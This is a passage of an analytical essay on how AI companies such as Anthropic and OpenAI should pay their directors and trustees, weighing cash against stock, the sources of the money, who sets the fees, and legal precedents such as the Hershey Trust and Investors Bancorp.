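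Fees widen the pool of candidates, but the candidates who need a fee in order to serve would also find it hardest to lose. The company can reduce this problem without appointing only rich people. It could appoint directors for one fixed term, so nobody has a reappointment to protect, and promise to pay the rest of the term's fees if the board removes a director for any reason except misconduct. An academic who relied on the fee could then vote against management without losing money she had budgeted for. If removed, she would still lose her influence and perhaps some prestige, but so would an unpaid director.

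A smaller fee would also help. At $50,000, it would make up about 22% of the academic's income, but that might not be enough for her to reduce her university work. The lowest fee is therefore not always the best, and a company has to decide how many hours it needs before it sets one.

Research on ordinary companies gives some reason to worry about unusually high fees. In *CEO compensation, director compensation, and firm performance* (2006), Ivan Brick, Oded Palmon and John Wald estimated what companies would normally pay their directors and chief executives, given the characteristics of the company, its chief executive and its governance. Companies that paid their directors more than estimated also tended to pay their chief executives more than estimated.

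Some companies may pay both their directors and their chief executive more because they are harder to run and oversee in ways that a researcher cannot easily measure. But Brick and his colleagues also found that excess pay was associated with poor company performance. If the extra money were buying better managers and more careful directors for a difficult business, there would be no obvious reason to expect worse results. The researchers concluded that the evidence was consistent with cronyism, in which directors and the chief executive are generous to one another.

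The study compares highly paid directors with normally paid ones rather than with volunteers, so it doesn't support abolishing fees. It suggests that an AI company should worry when its directors receive much more than their workload explains, especially if its managers are also unusually well paid. It doesn't show whether the same pattern would lead directors to approve unsafe models, though a director who is reluctant to challenge an executive's pay may also be reluctant to challenge that executive's judgment about safety.

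Mutual funds provide a closer comparison because their independent directors are supposed to protect investors from the firm that manages the fund. Peter Tufano and Matthew Sevick found in *Board structure and fee-setting in the U.S. mutual fund industry* (1997) that funds with smaller boards and a higher proportion of independent directors tended to charge investors less. They also found some evidence, though mixed, that funds that paid their independent directors relatively well charged investors more.

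A director might approve higher charges to keep a well-paid seat. Or complicated funds might need more work from both directors and managers. Tufano and Sevick's results do not clearly separate these explanations, or show how much pay it takes for a director to stop being independent. Still, they are a useful warning for AI companies, because a fund director resembles an AI overseer more than most corporate directors do. Both may have to protect outsiders from a profitable business whose managers they see regularly.

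### Money that could go to the mission

Charities usually expect their directors to serve without pay. Independent Sector, an association of US nonprofits and foundations, supports this practice in its *Principles for Good Governance and Ethical Practice*. It accepts that some charities may have good reasons to pay, such as the time or professional skill the work requires. It says those that do should compare their fees with what similar organizations pay, document the decision, and disclose the amount and the reasons to anyone who asks.

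Most nonprofits do not pay their directors. Francie Ostrower's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), a survey of more than 5,100 nonprofits, found that only 2% paid their board members, though 10% of those that spent over $40 million a year did. These figures show that unpaid boards are customary, but not that they are better. Large nonprofits have harder work and more money, so a simple comparison of paid and unpaid boards would partly compare different kinds of organization.

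The cost of paying directors is a concern for a small charity. A charity with a budget of $500,000 that pays eight directors $10,000 each spends 16% of its budget on the board. At OpenAI's nonprofit, the outside directors' fees in 2024 were $971,226, equal to almost 13% of the $7.6 million it gave in grants, but related businesses paid the fees rather than the nonprofit.

The Foundation is now so large that the amount it pays directors matters much less. Ten outside directors at $140,000 each would cost $1.4 million a year, or about 3% of the grants that Slashdot reports for 2025, and less than a thousandth of 1% of the Foundation's stake. Better oversight would easily be worth that much if it prevented even a minor disaster. But the Foundation's size does not justify unlimited pay. A rich charity can waste money more easily because nobody has to cut a program to cover the cost.

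US tax law allows a charity to pay its directors only reasonable compensation, and a director who receives more may have to return the excess and pay a tax on it. OpenAI reported no excess payments in 2024. Because the limit depends on what the work is worth, a reasonable fee could still make up most of a director's income.

### Does unpaid service show commitment?

A person willing to serve without pay may care more about the mission than someone who wants $540 an hour, so offering no fee can help a board select directors who are committed to it. Unpaid directors may also find it easier to persuade employees and the public that they are acting for the mission, since nobody can accuse them of protecting their income.

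Leaving directors unpaid doesn't reliably screen out people with other interests, because a director of OpenAI still learns about the company's plans, meets powerful people and gains prestige. Musk and Hoffman both served without pay, and each later helped start a competing AI company. They may have been sincere about OpenAI's mission when they served, but their willingness to work for nothing revealed little about their other interests.

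Similarly, Karnofsky never received a fee as an OpenAI director, but he would have had an obvious conflict of interest if he had stayed on the board. He left in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic.

A modest fee need not eliminate the signal, because a candidate who could earn $1,000 an hour as a consultant and accepts $300 from the board is still giving up income. Her record is better evidence of how she might behave on the board. Someone who has turned down profitable work over a safety concern, or publicly disagreed with a powerful employer, has shown more than someone who merely waives a fee.

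### The legal protection that volunteers have

A director of a US charity can lose some legal protection by accepting pay. Under the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, volunteers, including directors, are generally not personally liable for harm they cause through ordinary carelessness while acting within their responsibilities. The Act does not cover anyone who receives compensation, apart from reasonable expenses, or more than $500 a year in other things of value instead of compensation.

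If an outsider claims that a charity's director negligently approved a dangerous program, the Act might protect the director, but only if the director is a volunteer. The Act refers to people who receive compensation but doesn't require the compensation to come from the charity, so a fee from a related company would probably end the protection too.

Paid directors can lose the liability protection that the Volunteer Protection Act gives volunteers, but that protection is limited and there are other ways to protect directors. The Act does not cover gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing, and it doesn't stop a charity from suing its own directors. Charities and companies can insure their directors and promise to cover their legal costs. Delaware law lets an organization's charter shield directors from paying damages for many failures of care, though not for disloyalty or bad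 faith.

The Act also covers only service to nonprofits and government bodies. The nine people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards could not rely on it for their decisions as directors of the company, even if they served unpaid. A candidate should ask what insurance she will have before she accepts a fee, but losing the Act's protection is a manageable drawback of paying her.

### Pay at the Hershey Trust

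The Hershey Trust Company in Pennsylvania shows what can go wrong when a rich charity pays its directors. It manages the fortune that the chocolate maker Milton Hershey left to a school for poor children. By 2016 the school's trust was worth about $12 billion and controlled The Hershey Company through roughly 80% of its votes. The arrangement resembled OpenAI's in that a charitable body controlled a large business and some people sat on both boards.

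The directors received substantial fees for overseeing the trust, and those who also served on the chocolate company's board received separate pay. Critics asked why overseeing a school for poor children had become so lucrative. The state attorney general's office had already reached an agreement with the trust in 2013 to tighten its governance. In 2016 the office accused the board of breaking that agreement, and its complaints included pay, conflicts of interest and directors who had served too long.

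In July 2016, the two sides reached a new agreement that limited directors' pay and restricted them to ten years of service. Several long-serving directors agreed to leave. The attorney general did not require directors to serve without pay. The state evidently considered paid directors acceptable if it limited their pay and tenure.

Limiting both pay and terms makes sense because a pay limit makes each year in the seat less valuable, and a term limit stops a director from treating the fee as permanent income. The trust's example also shows why relying on a board's restraint is risky. The trust had no outside owners who could object to directors' fees, and the children it was supposed to benefit had no vote. The OpenAI Foundation has no outside owners either, and most people who would benefit from its mission have no say in choosing its directors.

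But the case doesn't show that high fees caused the trust's problems. The trust also had internal disputes and weak controls on conflicts of interest, and even unpaid directors could have stayed too long or favored their friends. The case also doesn't show how well the limits worked. It is mainly useful as an example of an outside official setting limits after a charity's directors failed to control their own pay. An AI company could adopt similar limits without waiting for a complaint.

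### What the 2023 board crisis cannot show

Altman's dismissal in November 2023 does not settle whether directors should be paid. An opponent of pay could present it as proof that volunteers are more independent, because three of the four directors who voted to remove him, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, served without pay. They had no board fee to lose, and they were willing to dismiss a popular chief executive. The fourth, Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist, and ProPublica reported his salary that year as $300,000.

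A supporter of pay could answer that the same volunteers were not ready for the aftermath of dismissing Altman. They struggled to explain their decision to employees and investors, and he soon returned. Directors who received a proper fee and worked more hours might have gathered better evidence, prepared a public explanation or found a replacement the staff would accept. They might also have decided there was no good reason to dismiss him.

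This one crisis cannot establish whether paying the directors would have changed the outcome. A fee might have given them more time to prepare, or made one of them afraid to act. It would not have stopped most of OpenAI's employees from threatening to leave for Microsoft, or removed their financial interest in Altman's return. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the employees' letter, but he was an employee with many other ties to OpenAI, so his decision is weak evidence about the effect of paying outside directors.

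## Cash or stock, who pays and who decides

The three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 had no stake in OpenAI's business, while many of the employees who demanded his return did. A company that pays its directors has to choose between cash and stock. It also has to decide where the money comes from and who sets the amount, because a director may hesitate to offend anyone who can cut her pay.

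### Why ordinary companies pay in stock

A director who receives only cash earns the same whether the company does well or badly. If she lets managers overpay for an acquisition, the stockholders lose money and she doesn't. Paying her in stock gives her a share of the loss. Young companies also pay directors in stock to save cash.

Some evidence suggests that stock makes directors more demanding. Sanjai Bhagat, Dennis Carey and Charles Elson found in *Director Ownership, Corporate Performance, and Management Turnover* (1999) that badly performing companies were more likely to replace their chief executives when outside directors owned more stock by dollar value. This doesn't prove that the stock caused the dismissals, since demanding people may be more willing to invest in a company they oversee. But a board must be willing to dismiss a chief executive to protect the company's mission, so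 the finding counts in favor of stock at an AI company too.

At an ordinary company, stock rewards directors for doing what the law already requires. *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* (Yosifon, 2026) explains that the law forbids them to sacrifice profit for any other goal. Directors of a public-benefit corporation may have to make that sacrifice. Anthropic's prospectus mentions delaying or abandoning opportunities, according to NDTV Profit, and a director who held stock would bear part of the cost herself.

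When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it pointed out that stockholders normally elect directors, can sue them and often pay them in stock, all of which pushes directors to put stockholders first. The Trust changed who elects most of the board, but not who can sue them. Three years later, Anthropic adopted a policy of paying its outside directors mostly in stock.

### Harm that falls on other people

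Stock can also make a director cautious, since a catastrophe would destroy most of its value. But a stockholder can lose no more than her shares are worth, however much damage the company does to everyone else.

Suppose a company is worth $1.1 trillion, and delaying its next model would cut that by 5%, or $55 billion. Releasing the model without delay has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of harm to other people. The release would cost stockholders $11 billion on average, which is less than the delay would cost them, so they do better by going ahead. If the harm to other people is included, the average cost rises to $111 billion, about twice the cost of the delay.

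A director with $1.3 million of stock has the same financial incentive as the stockholders, on a smaller scale. The delay would cost her $65,000, and the release would cost her $13,000 on average. In this example, the delay is better for everyone together once the chance of disaster passes about 0.5%, but it is better for her stock only if that chance is above 5%. Between those two figures, her stock gives her a reason to prefer the release even though the delay is better overall. These numbers are invented, and real boards can't estimate the odds so precisely, but the gap exists whenever outsiders would suffer most of the harm. Anthropic made the same general argument in 2023, saying that the more a company's actions affect people who have no contract with it, the less its usual governance will serve them.

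Stock options are worse than stock because they can reward a director for approving a gamble that loses shareholders money on average. An option is a right to buy a share later at a set price, so its holder gains if the share rises above that price but loses nothing more however far it falls below. Suppose the share trades at $83, and the board can take a gamble with an even chance of moving it to $116 or $33. The average result is $74.50, a loss for shareholders. A director with an option to buy at $83 would make $33 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of $16.50. If the board refused the gamble and the price stayed at $83, the option would expire worthless.

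### Delaware's rule on directors' stock

Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning stock in a PBC does not "alone" give a director a conflict of interest when she balances profit against the company's other obligations, unless the same holding would create a conflict at an ordinary company. For example, if a buyer offered a better price for one class of shares than for another, a director who owned only the favored class would have a conflict at either kind of company.

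Delaware's legislature added the rule in 2020, as part of changes that Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* expected to make it easier for companies to become PBCs. Section 365(b) protects only disinterested decisions, so if owning stock counted as a conflict, directors who own stock would lose that protection whenever they weighed profit against safety.

Under Section 365(c), a director's failure to balance the interests is not bad faith or a breach of loyalty if she has no conflict, unless the company's charter makes it one. Delaware lets a charter shield directors from damages for most other failures. A stockholder who sued over a failure to balance the interests would therefore have to seek a court order instead of money (Practical Law, 2020).

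There are good reasons for this rule. Founders and investors fill most startup boards, and nearly all of them own stock. If every holding counted as a conflict of interest, these directors would risk personal liability for routine decisions about prices or wages, which affect stockholders, customers and workers at once. Only stockholders can sue over such decisions, and most who do presumably want more profit, so removing the rule could make directors more afraid to protect the mission.

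The rule's weakness is that its exception depends on what would be a conflict at an ordinary company, where a gain shared by all stockholders is harmless. A PBC's board must weigh that gain against the public's interests, and a director who owns stock shares in the gain.

The definition of "disinterested" in section 144, on conflicted transactions, also does not count benefits that a director shares with stockholders generally. That definition applies only to section 144, as Young Conaway's *DE Transactional Corporate Law Update April 2025* (2025) points out, so a court need not adopt it for a PBC. But section 365(c) makes it hard for a court to reach a different result about stock.

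The rule makes sense for deciding which directors should have to pay damages, but it is a poor guide to who should vote on releasing a model. A company can set a higher standard for itself by banning some directors from owning stock, or by amending its charter so that a failure to balance counts as disloyalty.

### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic had no formal pay policy for outside directors in 2025. It adopted one in September 2026, and Financial Express sets out its terms along with the trustees' pay:

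| | Outside directors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly stock | $325,000, from the 2027 annual meeting | None |
| Extra for a chair | $30,000 for chairing a committee | $25,000 for chairing the Trust |
| May they own Anthropic shares? | Yes | No |

An outside director who doesn't chair a committee will thus receive $425,000 a year, the same amount that the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, receives in cash. Anthropic values the two jobs about equally, but it pays 76% of the director's total in stock. Some stock awards came before the policy, including Vas Narasimhan's 6,280 restricted stock units, which were worth about $520,000 at the offering price.

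Trustees may not buy or hold Anthropic's shares, and their pay may not depend on the company's profits or actions. If the board delays a model and the share price falls, a trustee's fee stays the same, so she can judge the directors who made the decision without considering her own finances.

The drawback of this division is that the trustees, who have no stock, elect most of the board and advise it, but don't vote on what the company does. The directors do. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. As outside directors, both qualify for the yearly stock awards, and Narasimhan and his wife already have about $14 million of stock through their company. Anthropic could argue that a PBC's directors must consider investors, and that the trustees can replace directors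 who consider them too much. But the founders on the board already have a very strong financial interest in the share price, so the outside members of a safety committee don't need one too.

Anthropic can't easily argue that good people would refuse to serve without stock. Since July 2026 the Trust has recruited Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). Anthropic also doesn't need to save cash. Paying each of five outside directors the whole $425,000 in cash would cost about $1.6 million more a year, which is negligible for a company with over $33 billion of revenue in nine months.

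The ban on trustees' shares doesn't cover shares held by a charity that a trustee helps run. Anthropic plans to give 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Shah will be one of the fund's first managers. At the offering price, 5% of the company is worth about $55 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would leave the fund with $5.5 billion less for charitable work. Shah would lose nothing himself, but he might reasonably regret the fund's loss. The same concern applies to the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. The Trust could avoid this concern by choosing a chair who doesn't help run the fund.

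### A director with four years of stock

Suppose an outside director joins Anthropic's board with no shares, receives $325,000 of stock in each of four years and sells none of it. Ignoring tax, she would then have $1.3 million of stock if the price stayed flat. A 10% fall would cost her $130,000, which is more than her $100,000 annual cash retainer and equal to a committee chair's total cash pay for a year.

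A fall of that size is quite possible. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading. That fall of about 13% would have cost the director about $167,000. Her stake could also grow without new grants. If the share price tripled, she would have $3.9 million of stock, and a 10% fall would cost her $390,000.

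The example shows the direction and size of the director's financial incentive, but not how she would vote. An academic with $1 million in other savings would lose almost 6% of her wealth in the 10% fall. A director with $1 billion would lose about 0.01%. The Reuters report in The Standard describes Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, as a billionaire, so $325,000 a year in stock seems unlikely to sway him. It also seems unlikely to make him more diligent, which was the point of paying in stock.

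Rich people may still care about small gains, and a director can also take a falling share price as public criticism of her work. She might still vote for a delay because she takes the danger seriously, or because a disaster would ruin her reputation. Bhagat, Carey and Elson's finding suggests that stock affects some directors, but it concerns dismissals of chief executives for poor performance. Nobody has tested whether stock makes directors less willing to delay a dangerous product.

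The founders have far more at stake than the outside directors. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, has about 241 million shares, including some options and stock units, according to Financial Express. They are worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but a 10% fall in the share price would still cost her about $400 million on the fifth she keeps. The board needs outside directors who can judge a costly delay differently from the founders, but paying them in stock, even in much smaller amounts, also gives them a financial interest in avoiding one.

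A director can reduce her exposure to the share price by selling each grant as soon as the rules permit. If she never held more than one year's award, a 10% fall in the price would cost her at most $32,500. Many listed companies instead require directors to keep stock worth several times their cash retainer. At Anthropic, a minimum of five times the retainer would be $500,000. Such a minimum suits investors who want directors to share their losses. If a mission-bound company insists on paying in stock, it would make more sense to set a maximum holding and a fixed schedule of sales, so that no director has to choose when to sell.

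Cash is a better way than stock to pay most outside directors of a mission-bound company, and it wouldn't make them more dependent on their seats. A director who expects $425,000 next year would lose that income if she left the board, whether the company pays it in cash or in stock. Paying in cash removes the additional effect of her accumulated shares.

### Money from the company being overseen

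Both of Anthropic's bodies depend on the company for money. Anthropic paid the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, which Financial Express describes as separate from Shah's fee. Five trustees would together earn about $1.5 million in that time, so even if the $8.4 million included all their fees, most of it must have been for something else, perhaps staff, lawyers and advisers.

An overseer has little to fear from a payer that can't stop, delay or change her fee. Trustees' pay may not vary with the company's profits or actions, which removes the most obvious danger. Anthropic has more control over the Trust's other resources. According to the lawyers who designed the Trust, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, trustees can request whatever information or resources their purpose reasonably requires, but Anthropic can refuse if the expense is clearly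 unreasonable and plainly exceeds the benefit to the Trust. If the trustees wanted $20 million to have outside experts repeat the company's safety tests, the two sides might disagree about whether Anthropic could refuse. A refusal could harm oversight more than a cut in the trustees' fees would.

Reappointment is another source of pressure. Under the arrangements announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Suppose a professor earns $250,000 from her university and $400,000 from the Trust. She gets 62% of her income from a post that comes up for renewal every year, and the chief executive of the company she is supposed to check must be consulted on who fills it. Her fellow trustees are free to ignore his or her opinion, but she can't be sure they will. The lawyers present short terms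 as a way to make trustees accountable to one another, but a four-year term with a power to remove trustees who neglect the job would work equally well.

In 2024, OpenAI's outside directors were paid by related businesses rather than by the nonprofit. The Foundation could now afford to pay them itself, so that the company couldn't withhold the money. This would make little difference while nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also run the company's board. It would matter more for Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board and whose main task is to restrain the company.

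### Directors who set their own pay

The company pays its directors, but in most companies the directors themselves decide how much, because the Delaware Code lets a board fix its own members' pay unless the charter or bylaws restrict that power. This keeps managers from cutting the fees of a difficult board, but it also lets directors pay themselves generously. Open Casebook's *In re Investors Bancorp, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* notes that directors naturally lean toward larger amounts, so if a stockholder challenges their pay, a court may make them prove that both the process and the amount were fair.

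In 2015, stockholders of Investors Bancorp, a New Jersey bank holding company, approved a plan that reserved stock for employees and directors. The plan capped the total stock for directors but let the board decide individual awards. Within weeks, the board gave its ten outside directors awards averaging about $2.2 million each, compared with average pay of about $133,000 the year before. When stockholders sued, the directors argued that stockholders had approved the awards by approving the plan.

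The trial court accepted this argument, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed its decision in *In re Investors Bancorp, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2017). As Gibson Dunn (2018) explains, the stockholders had approved only general parameters, so the directors would have to show that the specific awards were fair. Directors can avoid that burden if stockholders approve the specific awards or a formula that fixes them. Shearman & Sterling's *Stockholder Ratification Defense Limit* (2017) adds that the Supreme Court did not decide whether a vote on "meaningful limits" might also be enough.

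In a larger dispute, a Detroit pension fund for police officers and firefighters sued in 2020, alleging that Tesla's directors had paid themselves far too much, mainly in stock options, whose value soared with the share price. The directors denied wrongdoing and defended the options as a way to align their interests with investors'. In 2023 they agreed to return cash and options worth about $735 million and to forgo pay for 2021 to 2023. A Delaware judge approved the settlement in January 2025. It didn't establish that the pay was unfair, but the case shows how far stock-based pay can grow beyond what is reasonable for part-time work. This is a particular risk at an AI company whose value may multiply within a few years.

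Anthropic's policy is much more restrained than either of these examples. It specifies a dollar amount for each director, so the board has little discretion over individual awards. If stockholders approved the amounts, the policy would resemble the kind of formula that remains valid under *Investors Bancorp*. But their approval would do little to reassure the public, since Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general vote and the founders serve on the board with the directors whose pay they would be approving.

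These lawsuits also address the amount of directors' pay, not whether it comes in cash or stock. A court would probably consider $425,000 a year reasonable at a company worth over $1 trillion. A stockholder who sued would be complaining that the directors had taken too much of the company's money. Members of the public might complain that owning stock made the directors care too much about its price, but they can't sue.

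Directors who are independent of management still have a conflict of interest when they set their own pay. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revised prospectus states that its compensation committee consists entirely of independent directors. The board must therefore have judged Narasimhan, the committee's chair, to be independent even though he holds shares. Such a committee is well suited to setting executives' pay, but if it recommended directors' fees, its members would be recommending their own.

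### Reasonable pay at a charity

Charities can follow an IRS procedure to show that they pay a director or executive no more than a reasonable amount. People with no conflict of interest must approve the pay in advance. They must rely on suitable comparisons, such as what similar organizations pay for similar work, and record their reasons at about the time they decide. The IRS then presumes that the pay is reasonable and can tax any excess only if it produces good evidence to the contrary.

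The OpenAI Foundation would find it hard to meet the first condition. If all ten outside directors receive fees, all ten have a conflict of interest in setting them. Sam Altman, the only other director, would have no personal interest in the fees, but a chief executive should not set the pay of the people who supervise him. He would probably fail the condition anyway, because it excludes anyone whose own pay is approved by those who benefit from the decision. The Foundation could instead ask a few outsiders to set the fees, perhaps a retired judge and two people who have run large charities. A board may legally set its own fees, but it then loses the presumption.

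The procedure is less useful for fees that the company pays. The tax rules cover benefits that a charity's insiders receive through a business it controls, but they generally define control of a corporation as owning more than half of its stock by votes or value. The Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group's stock at the restructuring, though it appoints the whole board. It could avoid uncertainty about whether the rules apply by following the procedure for both boards.

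Comparisons with other organizations can also mislead, because their directors don't do quite the same job. OpenAI could justify fees of several hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly in stock, if it compared itself with large technology companies, but might conclude that directors should receive nothing if it compared itself with other charities. The better starting point is how many hours a director has to work and what an expert of similar standing would charge for them.

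### Fixing the fee before anyone has to make trouble

A company that pays its overseers can protect their independence by setting aside their fees in advance. At present rates, four years of pay for five trustees would be $8.1 million, slightly less than Anthropic gave the Trust in nine months. Anthropic could put that sum into an account it could not draw on, and an independent institution could pay each trustee on a fixed schedule. The Trust's existing administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with a few narrow powers, might make these payments.

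The company should add another year's money to the prefunded account every year. If it waits until the account is nearly empty, the trustees will again depend on its goodwill in the final year. The account should cover staff and outside testing as well as fees. Otherwise, the company could still limit the Trust's access to information by not funding that work. Even a full account can't protect the Trust's other powers, which a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change without the trustees' consent.

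A simpler rule is to fix each director's fee when she takes office and allow no change until her term ends. The US Constitution does this for the president, whose salary Congress may neither raise nor lower during a term. The ban on increases is as important as the ban on cuts, because a company can reward a cooperative director as well as punish a difficult one. A company could apply the rule by letting the board vote on fees only for terms that have not yet begun. Directors who expect reappointment would still have an interest in the new rate, so the rule works best with term limits.

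If Anthropic's trustees set directors' pay and the directors set the trustees' fees, each group would have a reason to be generous to the other. The trustees might otherwise be well placed to set pay, since they choose most of the directors and can't own stock. An outside panel could instead recommend both pay scales every few years and publish its reasons. The company would then pay both groups without controlling the amounts, and no director or trustee would vote on their own pay.
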